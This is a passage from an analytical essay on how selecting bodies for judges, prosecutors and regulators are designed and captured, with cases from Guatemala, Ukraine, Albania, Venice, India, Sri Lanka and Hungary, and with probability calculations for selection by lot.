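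The Constitutional Court then annulled the first list of six because the commission had wrongly credited some judges' professional experience. After a new round of scoring, Zoila Morales Valdizón lost her place to a serving prosecutor. La Gaceta's *Guatemala presenta lista de seis candidatos al cargo de fiscal general* reports that several analysts had thought she was Arévalo's most likely choice. The professions had a role in this stage too, since the bar and the public university each choose one of the Constitutional Court's five judges.

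On 5 May Arévalo appointed Gabriel Estuardo García Luna, a former judge who was on the new list, to take over on 17 May, and said the prosecution service would no longer serve political or private interests, according to Infobae's *Arévalo nombra a Gabriel Estuardo García Luna como nuevo Fiscal General* (2026). The commission deprived Arévalo of two possible candidates but still left him one he was willing to praise. The length of the list helped him, because the president needs only one name he likes, so a group that wants to dictate the appointment has to control all six. If the commission had sent a single name, as the Venice Commission recommended for seats on Serbia's judicial council, a majority of deans could have made the appointment themselves.

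### Ukraine's foreign experts

In 2018 Ukraine's parliament created a High Anti-Corruption Court to try senior officials. Few people trusted the existing courts, and the country's lenders and donors were pressing for judges whom the accused could not influence. The High Qualification Commission, which selects Ukrainian judges, ran the competition to choose the court's judges. The law attached a panel of foreigners, the Public Council of International Experts, to the commission.

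The High Qualification Commission appoints the panel's six members only from names that international organisations propose. Each member must have judged, prosecuted or supervised corruption cases in other countries for at least five years. The commission chose the first six on 6 November 2018, according to Ukrinform's *HQCJ elects six candidates for Public Council of International Experts*.

According to *Competition Commissions with the Participation of International (Foreign) Experts* (2026), a study by the Agency for Legislative Initiatives, a Ukrainian policy organisation, any three of the international experts can call a joint meeting with the High Qualification Commission about a candidate. The candidate stays in the competition only if a majority of the two bodies' combined membership, including at least half of the experts, votes in favour.

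Three experts can therefore start the process, but four of the six must withhold their votes to stop a candidate without help from the Ukrainian members. Fourteen members of the High Qualification Commission voted on the panel's appointment. If the same number voted on a candidate alongside the six experts, a majority would be 11 votes. The Ukrainians could supply all 11, but the candidate would still fail without the votes of at least three experts. The experts cannot put anyone on the court by themselves, because they have only six votes.

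At its first meeting, on 4 January 2019, the panel challenged eight candidates because of reasonable doubts that they met the criteria, according to Ukrinform's *International experts initiate veto on eight candidates for Ukraine's Anti-Corruption Court*. By the end of the month, the joint meetings had removed about 40 of the 113 candidates still in the competition. More than a third is a very high rate for people who had already passed the Ukrainian stages. It suggests that the domestic selectors had been willing to let many doubtful candidates through, that the foreign experts set a much stricter standard, or both.

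Foreign experts are useful as selectors because a Ukrainian government has little to offer them or threaten them with. Their careers are elsewhere, so they do not need promotion in Kyiv and will not appear before the judges they approve. No rule about who fills the seats on a selection panel can give a local judge or lawyer the same independence.

The same distance is the basis of the sovereignty objection. People whom no Ukrainian voter can remove have a decisive say over who may judge Ukrainians. On several of the later panels, the right to nominate members belongs to countries and organisations that have given Ukraine aid for judicial reform or for fighting corruption. A bill on "the Restoration of State Sovereignty", introduced in August 2025, would exclude foreign experts from forming judicial and law enforcement bodies and from managing state property. It was still with a parliamentary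 committee at the end of November 2025.

Part of the objection is answered by the fact that Ukraine's parliament created these seats by law and can abolish them by law. The foreigners on the anti-corruption panel can also only reject candidates. The objection is stronger against the later mixed panels, where three of the six members are foreign nominees. These panels normally need four votes, including two from foreign nominees. If the vote is tied at three to three, the side with at least two foreign nominees wins. One side always has at least two of the three, so this rule can settle every tie, which few deadlock rules can do. But it lets the majority of the foreign nominees decide the outcome of a tie, and on the panels that draw up lists of recommended candidates, that means they can approve candidates as well as reject them. The Venice Commission nevertheless praised giving foreign experts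 a deciding vote in the selection of constitutional judges, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Venice Commission*.

Candidates complain about how panels reach and explain their decisions. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives reviewed 143 interviews and found that panels applied different standards of integrity, often gave thin reasons and did not always publish their votes. A rejection by one panel can count against a candidate in the next competition, and it is unclear when a court may review it. The Agency recommends a right of appeal limited to procedural errors. Outsiders who cannot be pressured are also hard to hold to account, and requiring them to give reasons would make them somewhat more accountable without making them easier to pressure.

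Parliament gave the foreign members' seats expiry dates, and the table shows what the law provides for each.

| Panel and what it selects | Foreign nominees | What the law provides next |
|---|---|---|
| Public Council of International Experts: anti-corruption judges | 6 of 6 | Due to end in May 2026 after an 18-month extension; its work passes to the Public Integrity Council, which has no foreign members |
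| Competition commission: members of the High Qualification Commission | 3 of 6 | Ended on 1 June 2025; the next commission has no foreign nominees |
| Ethics Council: members of the High Council of Justice | 3 of 6 | The next council has no foreign nominees |
| Competition commission: disciplinary inspectors | 3 of 6 | Ends in October 2030 |
| Expert Council: judges of two new administrative courts | 3 of 6 | Formed in September 2025, with three-year terms; its work then passes to the Public Integrity Council |

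The original panel was still working in March 2026, when it took part in joint meetings on a new competition for 23 posts. That competition had attracted 205 applicants, of whom 73 reached the second stage, according to *Competition for the High Anti-Corruption Court* (2026) by the High Qualification Commission of Judges of Ukraine.

On two of the panels, representatives of the prosecutors, the bar and the National Academy of Legal Sciences will replace the three foreign nominees. Ukraine is moving from foreign selectors to professional ones, which is roughly where Guatemala started. Ukrainian civil society groups object that nobody has reformed the bodies that will now choose the selectors. A June 2025 bill would keep foreign experts involved for another three years in choosing High Qualification Commission members. In November 2025 the European Commission called for foreign experts to stay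 involved, including in selecting Supreme Court judges.

The European Commission can press Ukraine on this because Ukraine wants to join the European Union and needs its money. The foreign seats rest on temporary provisions in ordinary laws, so their legal position is weak. They have lasted because abolishing them would put that money and Ukraine's membership bid at risk. In this case the regress ends with a foreign power's leverage, which protects the selectors only as long as the government needs something from abroad.

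### What a draw does to a faction's chances

Choosing the selectors by lot is another way to address the problem of who selects them. There is no appointer to lobby, bribe or replace, and nobody knows in advance which people to influence.

Suppose that an office draws a panel of nine from a large pool, and that 30 per cent of the pool is loyal to one faction. Each seat then has a 0.3 chance of going to a loyalist. The faction controls the panel if it gets five or more seats, and the chance of that is the sum of the chances of getting exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine:

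*P* = Σ C(9, *i*) × 0.3^*i* × 0.7^(9 − *i*), for *i* from 5 to 9, which is about 0.099.

Here C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* seats out of nine. The faction gets its majority about one time in ten. The table gives the same calculation for other pools.

| Loyal share of the pool | Chance of a loyal majority on a panel of nine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 27% |
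| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |

Selection by lot limits the power of small factions, and it gives a majority faction less power than a winner-takes-all election would. A disciplined faction with 60 per cent of the pool could win every seat in such an election, but it would fail to control a panel chosen by lot about one time in four.

Frequent draws weaken the protection. A faction with 30 per cent of the pool has a 10 per cent chance of winning a panel majority in any one year, but if the office draws a new panel every year, the chance of at least one such majority within ten years is about 65 per cent. One may be enough if several important posts fall vacant that year. Requiring seven votes out of nine would let the faction appoint alone in less than one in 200 draws, but it would also let any three members block a candidate, and the faction will have at least three seats in 54 per cent of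 draws.

The calculation assumes a large pool and an honest draw. Albania's experience shows why the size of the pool matters.

### Albania's yearly draw

Since a constitutional reform in 2016, Albania's Justice Appointments Council has ranked the candidates for the Constitutional Court. In the first days of each December, the president draws the council's nine members for the following year by lot. They are always two Constitutional Court judges, one High Court judge, three other judges and three prosecutors. If the president does not hold the draw by 5 December, the speaker of parliament must hold it by 10 December. The ombudsman attends the draw as an observer. The Venice Commission's *Draft Opinion on the Appointment of Judges to the Constitutional Court* (2020) describes the procedure in detail.

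If parliament does not reach its three-fifths majority within 30 days, the candidate the Council ranked first gets the seat. Similar rules apply to the president's and the High Court's appointments. An outside selector would give both sides a reason to bargain if they could not predict its choice, but here the parties see the ranking before they vote. A party that likes the first-ranked candidate and holds just over two fifths of parliament can block agreement and wait out the 30 days.

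In its early years the Council barely functioned. The speaker drew the first Council in late January 2017, after its one-year term had begun. Albania was then starting to vet all its judges and prosecutors and dismiss those who failed. During 2017 some Council members resigned and others lost their posts through vetting, and the Council never met. A later Council met but decided nothing, probably because the vetting bodies had not yet cleared its members, according to I-CONnect's *Challenges for the Constitutional Court and Democracy in Albania*. Vetting could easily take longer than a year, and by then a new draw would have produced new members to vet.

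Vetting also depleted the groups from which the members were drawn. By February 2019 it had removed five constitutional judges, and three more had resigned. That left one judge, whose term had expired, on a court that was supposed to supply two members of the Council. The High Court was down to one judge out of 19 for a time, so that judge would have been the only possible choice in a draw for its seat. The Constitutional Court did not have enough judges to function until December 2020, according to Albanian Times' *Albanian High Court initiates application process for Constitutional Court vacancy*.

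Van Gerven Oei, writing for the news site Exit, accused the general prosecutor, Arta Marku, of an open conflict of interest, saying she had used transitional rules to enter herself as a candidate for the Council and make sure she got a seat. Whether or not he was right, a fair draw cannot correct an unfair choice of candidates, because someone makes that choice before the draw.

Since then the draws have become routine. Albanian Times' *New members of Council of Appointments in Justice system selected for 2025* reported that a public draw filled all nine seats for 2025, and Vox News' *Judicial Appointments Council, permanent and alternate members elected* (2025) reported that another on 3 December 2025 chose the members for 2026. Most of the early failures came from holding the draw during a purge of the judiciary, and a country that was not dismissing its judges could expect to avoid those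 failures.

The small groups remain a weakness, because a faction that holds five of the Constitutional Court's nine seats has a five in six chance of getting at least one of the court's two places on the Council. The Venice Commission welcomed the Council as a way to reduce political appointments but warned of corporatism, meaning that a profession looks after its own, since all the members are drawn from inside the justice system.

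Italy's plan had the same difficulty in another form. Judges and prosecutors elect most of Italy's judicial council, and organised factions within the profession have long dominated the elections. In October 2025 parliament approved a constitutional amendment, subject to a referendum in March 2026, to split the council in two, one for judges and one for prosecutors, and fill both by lot. The professional members would be drawn from all judges or all prosecutors, a pool of thousands that would be hard for anyone to pack. The lay members, a third of the total, would be drawn from a list of professors and lawyers elected by parliament. A majority that could fill that list with its supporters would have supporters in the lay seats whoever was drawn.

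### How Venice chose a doge

The Republic of Venice used selection by lot more elaborately than any modern state. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, it elected its head of state, the doge, through a ten-round procedure. The electorate was the Great Council, an assembly of men from the ruling families, about 480 of whom could vote in 1268.

A draw picked 30 members of the Great Council, and a second draw cut the 30 to nine. These nine elected 40 men. A draw reduced the 40 to 12, who elected 25. Another draw reduced the 25 to nine, who elected 45, and a last draw reduced the 45 to 11, who elected the 41 men who chose the doge. Until the last round, each new elector needed the approval of at least three quarters of those voting, for example seven out of nine. The doge needed 25 votes out of 41. No two members of one family could sit in the same group.

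The computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculated a faction's chance of winning under these rules. They assumed that the electorate splits into two factions whose members never change sides, and they ignored the rule about families. Under these assumptions, a faction with 30 per cent of a large electorate would win about 19 per cent of the time, roughly double its chance of controlling a single panel of nine by simple majority. The other 70 per cent would therefore lose about 19 per cent of the time, so bribing most of the electorate would not guarantee the result.

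The three-quarters rule made bargaining likely. If neither faction had seven of the nine votes at some stage, the two had to agree on whom to elect before the process could continue. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that the factions were more likely than not to need such an agreement once the smaller one had 138 of the 480 members, or 29 per cent. Either faction could then in theory have blocked the election forever, but no election of a doge ever stalled. The electors were a small group who had to go on living and trading together, which may explain this better than the voting rule does.

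Extra rounds helped minorities, but each pair added less than the one before, and Mowbray and Gollmann found that a version with seven rounds gives almost identical results. They suspect that the procedure was complex partly so that the ruling families could show one another, through a long public ritual, that they took the choice seriously and would accept the winner. A modern selecting body might want some public ritual too, since the losers of a draw have to believe that it was fair.

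The easiest way to cheat was through the person who drew the lots. At first this was an appointed member of the Great Council. In 1328 the Venetians gave the job to a boy, the first one a particular official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right place at the right time. The modern remedy is to combine random numbers from several independent sources so that the result is random if even one source is honest. Rival parties could each supply a number without having to trust the others.

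There is no similar remedy for control over the pool from which names are drawn. In 1297, 29 years after adopting its procedure for electing doges, Venice closed the list of families entitled to sit on the Great Council, and new families rarely got in afterwards. Of the 75 doges elected under the procedure over the next five centuries, 70 came from families that already had a seat in 1297. The draws could keep any one of those families from taking over, but they did almost nothing for anyone outside them. Selection by lot shifts the contest to who enters the pool, and a government that cannot influence a draw may still be able to change the eligibility rules.

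## Who may rewrite a selecting body: regulators in India, Sri Lanka and Hungary

A law or constitution sets the seats, thresholds, vetoes and draws of a selecting body. A government that can amend that text doesn't have to win votes inside the body, because it can replace the body. The body is therefore no more secure than the rule for amending the text.

Regulators illustrate this well because constitutions tend to say less about choosing them than about choosing judges. India's Supreme Court designed a panel to pick election commissioners, and parliament replaced it with an ordinary law nine months later. Sri Lanka's parliament has twice abolished a council that a two-thirds requirement was supposed to protect. In Hungary, Fidesz used a two-thirds rule to protect its way of choosing the media regulator, and that protection lasted until another party won two thirds of the seats.

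### India's third seat

The Election Commission of India runs national and state elections. It has a chief commissioner and, in recent decades, two others. The president appoints them under the constitution, subject to any law parliament makes, but for more than 70 years parliament made no law on how to choose them. The law ministry suggested names and the prime minister recommended one to the president, according to The Indian Express' *Election Commission like ‘guardian of democracy’*. The commissioners almost always came from the civil service.

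In November 2022, while the Supreme Court was hearing a challenge to this practice, the government filled a post that had been vacant since May. It completed the whole process in one day, which left the judges "mystified". In March 2023 they ordered the president to follow the advice of a committee made up of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition in the lower house and the chief justice. The order would apply only until parliament made a law.

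In December 2023, India's Parliament passed a law on appointing election commissioners. It kept the Supreme Court's three-member selection committee but replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister chosen by the prime minister. The prime minister and his minister therefore form a majority, whereas he previously needed the support of either the opposition leader or the chief justice. The court's committee never chose anyone, because no post fell vacant while it existed.

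Other parts of the Act add to the government's control. The law minister and two senior officials list five candidates, but the committee may choose someone else, under sections that Justice Dipankar Datta quotes in *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India on 23 September, 2026*. A vacancy on the committee does not by itself invalidate an appointment, so one could go ahead with the opposition's seat empty.

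By March 2024, shortly before a general election, a retirement and a resignation had left the chief commissioner on his own. Opponents of the Act asked the Supreme Court to suspend it, and on 13 March the court agreed to hear them on 15 March. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenges to the Appointment of Election Commissioners Act, 2023* reports that the president appointed two new commissioners, the first under the Act, the day before the hearing.

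The court then refused to suspend the Act. Justice Sanjiv Khanna said that suspension would cause "chaos and uncertainty" and that nobody had made allegations against the two men, according to India Today NE's *Supreme Court rejects suspension of Election Commissioners Act, 2023*. Both points were reasonable, but a government can rely on them whenever it appoints respectable people close to an election. In February 2025 the committee met to promote one of the two, Gyanesh Kumar, to chief commissioner. The opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi, asked it to wait until the court had ruled on the Act, but he had one vote against two.

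The full hearing began in May 2026. The Indian Express' *Supreme Court split verdict on CEC appointment law reference plea* (2026) summarises the defence that Solicitor General Tushar Mehta presented for the government. He said it was wrong to assume that the prime minister and a minister would not act in the interest of democracy just because they had a majority. He asked whether a prime minister who could not be trusted with this choice should also have to consult outsiders about his cabinet, and why the judiciary should be the only branch of the state considered trustworthy. The government could add that the opposition had no seat before 2023, so the Act left the opposition better off than it had been for most of India's history.

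The comparison with the cabinet is weak. Ministers carry out the prime minister's programme and leave office with him, while election commissioners supervise the vote that may remove him. Singh reports in *'No independent counterweight'* that Datta, one of the two judges hearing the case, thought it "far-fetched" to expect a cabinet minister to oppose the leader of the government. The petitioners' lawyer read out a blunter question from the parliamentary debate on the Act, which was why there should be a committee at all if the prime minister and his minister were the majority (LiveLaw's *Challenge To Election Commissioners' Law* (2026)). The opposition leader can put his dissent on record in the committee, but he can do little more.

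The petitioners' harder problem is the wording of the 2023 ruling they rely on. They argue that it binds parliament and that only a constitutional amendment could displace it. The judges doubted this on the first day of the hearing. They noted that the ruling filled a gap until parliament made a law, and asked how it could apply after that, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court examines validity of excluding CJI from Election Commission selection panel*. The petitioners have a better argument if the constitution's provisions on equality and on the Election Commission require any such law to keep the commission independent.

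On 23 September 2026 the two judges disagreed about who should decide the case. Datta wanted to go on hearing it and said that, at first sight, the Act did not seem to ensure an independent selection. Justice Satish Chandra Sharma thought a larger bench should hear it, as the government had asked. They sent the papers to the chief justice, who must consider whether to form a larger bench. Supreme Court Observer's case list, *article 324*, has entries up to late October but gives no hearing date after 23 September.

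The dispute is about how hard it should be to change the selecting body. A simple majority can decide who picks the people who run elections if parliament may pass any law it likes. But if the court strikes down the Act and requires an independent selector, a government that wants to regain its two votes on the selecting body will have to amend the constitution. That takes two thirds of the members voting in each house, and the governing coalition does not have that majority in the lower house.

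### Sri Lanka's Constitutional Council

Sri Lanka requires a two-thirds vote in parliament to change its selecting body, the Constitutional Council. The Council recommends the members of independent commissions, including those for elections, the police and the civil service. The president also needs its approval to appoint senior judges, the attorney general and the auditor general. Parliament has 225 members, so 150 votes are enough to amend the constitution and rewrite the Council.

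Amendments to Sri Lanka's constitution also need a referendum if they affect any of a short list of provisions, such as those on the unitary state, the place of Buddhism and the national flag. The Council, which chooses the country's election commissioners, is not on the list, so it can be changed without a referendum.

| Amendment | What it did | Vote in parliament |
|---|---|---|
| 17th (2001) | Created a Constitutional Council of ten, whose approval the president needed | Almost unanimous |
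| 18th (2010) | Replaced it with a Parliamentary Council of five, which could only comment on the president's choices | 161 to 17 |
| 19th (2015) | Restored a Council of ten with the power to refuse, made up of seven politicians and three outsiders | More than 210 in favour, one against |
| 20th (2020) | Brought back the Parliamentary Council of five | 156 to 65 |
| 21st (2022) | Restored the Council of ten, again with three outsiders | More than 170 in favour, one against |

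The amendments that strengthened the Council had much broader support than those that weakened it, but the same threshold applied to both. More than 210 members voted for the 2015 version, and 156 were enough to remove it five years later.

Sri Lankan presidents accepted a strong Council when they were politically weak. In 2001 President Chandrika Kumaratunga had lost her majority in parliament and needed the votes of a smaller party, which made the reform a condition of its support. In 2015 a new president governed with a minority in parliament, and in 2022 mass protests over an economic collapse had just driven the previous president from office. The amendments of 2010 and 2020 both followed big election victories by the Rajapaksa family. Each time, their alliance won slightly fewer than the 150 seats needed for a two-thirds majority and made up the difference with small parties and opposition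 members who changed sides. A government can reach two thirds more easily when it has ministries and other favours to offer.

The first Council stopped working before parliament abolished it. Most of its members' terms ended in 2005, the smaller parties could not agree on whom to nominate, and the president left the other seats empty. For the next five years, presidents appointed commissioners and judges without it. A strict amendment rule would not have helped, because presidents bypassed the Council without changing the text. A selecting body also needs a way to fill its seats when those responsible for filling them fail to do so.

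The present Council has shown that it can refuse a president. The post of auditor general fell vacant in April 2025, and the Council rejected several of the president's nominees before unanimously approving one on 3 February 2026, according to Ada Derana's *Constitutional Council unanimously approves new Auditor General* (2026). The refusals left the country without even an acting auditor general after early December. The prime minister and the opposition leader had agreed on the Council's three outside members in January 2026, according to Ada Derana's *PM and Opp. Leader agree on civil society reps to Constitutional Council* (2026).

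The government could remove this obstacle at any time. It won 159 seats in 2024, and in September 2026 it passed a 22nd Amendment, on the chief justice's term and retirement, by 158 votes to 63 (Onlanka's *Sri Lanka Parliament passes 22nd Amendment with 158 votes* (2026)). The Supreme Court had ruled that the amendment needed a two-thirds majority in parliament but no referendum (Onlanka's *Supreme Court rules no referendum needed for Sri Lanka's 22nd Amendment* (2026)). The same 158 votes could have replaced the Council, but the president instead sent the Council new names for auditor general. Abolishing it a third time might be unpopular, but that political restraint may not last.

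### Hungary's Media Council

Fidesz used the two-thirds majority it won in 2010 to get past the old amendment rules and to write new ones. It merged Hungary's telecommunications and broadcasting regulators into one media authority, whose Media Council could impose large fines on broadcasters, newspapers and websites. The prime minister appointed the authority's president, and parliament elected the Media Council by a two-thirds vote, all for nine-year terms. Kovács and Tóth (2011), in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, pointed out that these officials could serve out their terms even if the government lost the next election.

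The committee that nominated the Media Council had one member from each parliamentary group, like the old committee for constitutional judges, but it weighted each member's vote in proportion to the size of their group. The committee was supposed to look for consensus, and if it found none, two thirds of the weighted votes were enough to nominate. Fidesz and its ally had more than two thirds, so they could choose every nominee.

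The authority's president was also the only candidate for chair of the Media Council. If parliament refused to elect her, she would chair it anyway, without a vote. Lundgren and Fischerová (2013) concluded in *Request for the opening of a monitoring procedure in respect of Hungary*, a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, that this system could not guarantee the regulator's independence. The Council of Europe's secretary general had asked for parliament to elect the authority's president and for someone else to chair the Media Council. The government agreed only to limit the president to one term.

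Fidesz protected these rules in two ways. In July 2010 it made all media laws "cardinal" laws, which parliament can change only with the votes of two thirds of the members present. In December it added to the constitution the prime minister's power to appoint the authority's president. A new government with an ordinary majority would have had to keep both the selection rules and the people chosen under them.

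The nine-year terms did not fix the date of each appointment, because a president could resign early. In 2021 the authority's president, Mónika Karas, resigned about a year early, and Viktor Orbán's government had András Koltay appointed for a new nine-year term. If Karas had served her full term, the post would have come up after the April 2022 election, when somebody else might have been prime minister.

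Tisza was able to replace the rules because it won a two-thirds majority of its own in April 2026. Its media law passed by 145 votes to 39, according to Digi24's *Sistemul instituțional al mass-media publice va fi în totalitate transformat în Ungaria*, and took effect on 26 July. The governing party now proposes three members of the Media Council and the opposition groups propose three. A temporary parliamentary committee picks a candidate for chair after an open call for applications, according to HVG's *Elmondta a Tisza, miért maradt ki a MÚOSZ a Médiatanács tagjait jelölő* (2026).

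This rule is much better for the opposition than the one Tisza inherited, and better than the one it kept for constitutional judges. But with three members on each side, the chair could decide every close vote. The committee that picks the candidate has three governing members and two from the opposition. Four media industry organisations take part in its discussions. They qualify because they have had co-regulation contracts with the media authority for at least two years, so the authority has some influence over who advises on its leadership. Hungary's journalists' association, which has more than 2,500 members, has no such contract, so it cannot take part.

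The same law set up a nine-member board to oversee public broadcasting, with three members each from the government side, the opposition and professional organisations. The draft law already contained such evenly balanced bodies. Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, welcomed them but warned that some other rules in the draft could be abused to undermine editorial independence.

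Portfolio's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026) also questioned the speed of the bill, which individual Tisza MPs introduced, and said that some old loopholes remained. Fidesz had often used MPs' bills in its first years in power, because Hungarian law required public consultation only on government bills. Lundgren and Fischerová counted 199 bills from governing MPs that parliament adopted between May 2010 and the end of 2012. A duty to consult does little to slow an amendment if the government can have an MP introduce it.

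### Five ways to protect the rule

An ordinary law protects a selecting body only while the government is content with that body, as India's Act and Poland's 2017 law both show. The advantage is that the next majority should be able to repair a bad rule just as easily, though Poland's next majority could not get its repeal past two presidents.

A supermajority requirement gives real protection in most parliaments, but it failed in Hungary in 2010 and in Sri Lanka in 2010 and 2020. In Hungary, the voting system had given Fidesz and its ally 68 per cent of the seats for 53 per cent of the votes. The requirement can also prevent a large majority of voters from getting rid of a bad rule. If Tisza had won 60 per cent of the seats, it would have needed opposition votes to change the Media Council, whose members parliament had elected in 2019 for nine years.

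Raising the vote threshold doesn't help if a smaller majority can repeal the rule that sets it. In the 1990s Hungary's parliament added a rule requiring a four-fifths vote to approve the procedure for drafting a new constitution. The text did not explicitly require four fifths to repeal the rule itself, and in July 2010 Fidesz repealed it by two thirds, in the same amendment that changed the nomination of constitutional judges. The political theorist Andrew Arato objected, as Kovács and Tóth note, that a two-thirds vote could not remove a four-fifths requirement. His objection makes sense, since the rule was otherwise pointless, but nobody enforced the requirement. Drafters can avoid this dispute by stating that the amendment rule applies to itself.

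Some countries require two successive parliaments to approve a constitutional amendment. In Sweden, parliament must adopt the same text twice, by a simple majority each time, with a general election in between. Voters can therefore remove a government before its amendment passes. This rule would probably have stopped both of Sri Lanka's weaker councils, because the government that proposed each of them lost the next parliamentary election. It is also stronger than the delay in Israel's amendment, which took effect after the election unless the new Knesset repealed it, because a Swedish amendment fails if the new parliament does nothing.

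Hungary is the case that defeats this protection. Fidesz won two thirds again in 2014 and could have confirmed its amendments then. The rule would have cost it four years, which matters when the aim is to fill vacancies, but it would not have stopped it. A bad rule lasts longer as well. Sri Lanka's repair of 2022 would have had to wait for the election of November 2024. (These are guesses about governments that faced different rules. A party that needed to win twice might have drafted something milder, or called an early election.)

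A referendum takes the decision away from politicians, and it can stop a party with a larger share of seats than of votes. It failed most clearly in Turkey, where 58 per cent of voters in 2010 approved a package that enlarged the Constitutional Court and the council that appoints judges. In 2017, during a state of emergency, about 51 per cent approved another package, which let the president and parliament choose the council's members between them. Both times, people had to vote on the whole package, so they could not reject the change of selectors and still support the rest. Asking a separate question for each selecting body would reduce this problem.

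A referendum requirement can also fail because the selecting body is left off the list of provisions that need one, as in Sri Lanka. A government may also offer a substitute for a referendum. When Hungary's opposition asked for a referendum on the new constitution in 2011, Fidesz refused and sent voters a questionnaire with 12 questions, many of which had little to do with the constitution. About 900,000 of some eight million people replied. The drawback of a real referendum is that reformers must win a national campaign over a technical rule that few voters have heard of, and they may lose even if hardly anyone defends the rule.

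The last protection is to require the selecting body's own consent to changes. None of these countries uses it. It would have let Sri Lanka's Council veto its own abolition, and it would have worked against any government that had not yet won control of the body. It would have failed in Poland, where the judges the Sejm chose for the National Council in 2018 could have vetoed every later attempt to restore election by peers. India's committee, which has a government majority, would have the same power now. An empty body is also a problem, since Sri Lanka's Council had no members to give or refuse consent after 2005.

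Requiring a selecting body's consent to changes therefore protects a captured body as well as a good one, and it makes bad rules the hardest to change. Even an honest body may refuse a sensible reform that would remove its members. It would be safer to give the body a limited power, for example to delay a change until after the next election or to force a second vote with a higher threshold, but not to block the change forever.

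### Binding later majorities

All of these protections except the ordinary law face the same democratic objection. They let people who are no longer in power decide what a newly elected majority may change. Critics can ask why an old parliament's view of who picks the regulator should count for more than a new one's.

Hungary gives the objection considerable support. Lundgren and Fischerová found that the new constitution required two-thirds laws on about 26 subjects, including family protection, pensions and taxation. They concluded that Fidesz was trying to keep its policies in place beyond its term, and that it would have a veto over the next government unless another party also won two thirds. Fidesz also raised the majority for electing the chief prosecutor from a simple one to two thirds, and let the incumbent stay if parliament could not agree on a successor. A party that already has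 two thirds gives up nothing by requiring two thirds, so the new threshold restricts only later, weaker governments, even though it looked like a concession to consensus.

The reply is that selection rules differ from policies on pensions or taxes. A new majority can reverse a tax, but one may not form if the old majority chose the people who run the election or regulate the news. A simple majority that controls the selection rule can also bind later majorities by changing the rule and then making nine-year appointments. Lundgren and Fischerová accept supermajority requirements for this kind of rule because they stop a ruling party from changing the rules in its own interest and make the parties look for agreement.

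The reply works for a rule that treats government and opposition alike, but not for Hungary's 2010 media laws, which protected one party's appointees. One test of a rule is whether the people who adopted it would accept it in opposition. Another is the size of the majority that adopted it, since a parliament should not require more votes for repeal than it could gather for adoption. By that standard, Sri Lanka's parliament could fairly have required 200 votes to undo the 2015 Council, and the 156 members who voted against it in 2020 would have fallen well short.

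## Whether new selectors change decisions

A government that changes who selects judges expects the new selectors to pick people who will decide differently. If it then wins more cases, the new judges are only one possible explanation. Sitting judges may also have become more cautious, or the government may have started passing different laws.

The best evidence comes from constitutional courts, because the government has a clear interest in most of their cases, and judges who disagree can publish dissents. Researchers know much less about ordinary courts, where most judges work.

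### Hungary's constitutional judges

The 2015 study by the Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee covers 23 rulings from the three years after September 2011, on subjects such as the media, churches, elections and the retirement age of judges. The organisations counted a ruling as a loss for the government if the court annulled any part of a law that the governing parties had passed, and as a win otherwise. Hungary's Constitutional Court does not publish votes, so they assumed that any judge who did not write or join a dissent had supported the majority.

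The government lost the first ten cases. In April 2013 the judges whom the governing parties had chosen under their new rule became a majority of the court, and the government won ten of the next 13 cases.

But the constitution changed at almost the same time. In March 2013 parliament passed the Fourth Amendment, which wrote into the constitution several rules that the court had struck down, including a narrow definition of the family and a power to punish people for sleeping rough. It also voided the court's older rulings and barred it from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. After that, any group of judges would have found less to annul. The organisations, which were critics of the government, had also picked the 23 cases for their importance, and another selection might have given a different result.

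The dissents are better evidence than the government's win rate, because judges who sit on the same case face the same law and the same limits on their powers. Six of the eight new judges dissented in the government's favour in at least two thirds of the cases it lost, so most of them were siding with the government before they had enough votes to win. The other two were more independent. Péter Szalay supported the government's interests in 57 per cent of his cases and István Stumpf in about a third, although Stumpf had been a minister in Viktor Orbán's first government.

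*The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court* (Szente, 2016) covers every divided ruling in which the full court reviewed the new parliamentary majority's legislation between the summer of 2010 and 2014. Of these 37 rulings, 29 came from direct challenges to a law and eight from individual complaints. Szente scored a judge's position in each ruling as 1 if it favoured the government and 0 if it favoured the opposition, then averaged each judge's scores. If the majority of judges annulled only minor details while the minority wanted to annul the whole law, he counted the majority as favouring the government.

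The choice of cases and the coding affect the judges' scores. Imre Juhász sided with the government in every case in the organisations' study, but in only 82 per cent of those in Szente's. The table groups the judges by who nominated them and averages their scores.

| How the judge was chosen | Judges | Average support for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Left's nominee, before 2010, with the right's agreement | 4 | 15% |
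| Joint nominee of both sides | 1 | 43% |
| Right's nominee, before 2010, with the left's agreement | 3 | 53% |
| Governing parties' nominee, after the rule changed | 8 | 81% |

(The last row leaves out Mihály Bihari, as Szente does. Bihari was a former Socialist MP whom the new majority elected in 2010, and he sided with the government in a quarter of his 12 cases.)

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, which differ by 28 percentage points. The same political side nominated both groups, but it needed the left's agreement for the first and nobody's for the second. Six of the eight new judges sat on at least 30 of the 37 cases, so the two groups were mostly judging the same laws. However, the older group has only three members, whose scores range from 36 to 78 per cent, so one different appointment could have changed their average a lot. A separate study by Pócza and colleagues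 found a similar split in the dissents, with some right-wing judges from before 2010 beginning to dissent together with the left-wing ones (as described in Dalla Pellegrina, Kantorowicz and colleagues, 2025, *Judicial transformation*).

The low score of the left's nominees is harder to interpret, because they may have been partisan or many of the laws may really have been unconstitutional, as European institutions said of several. Szente accepts that the second explanation is partly right but thinks it cannot account for such a close match between judges and parties. He is probably right that politics mattered, since the two sides' nominees read the same laws and kept reaching different conclusions. But the scores measure only how far apart the judges were, not which group was closer to the correct legal answer.

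Leaving out unanimous rulings could also make the court look more divided than it was. But there were only nine, and including them would have changed most scores very little. The biggest change Szente reports is for András Bragyova, the judge least favourable to the government, whose score would have risen from 3 to 15 per cent.

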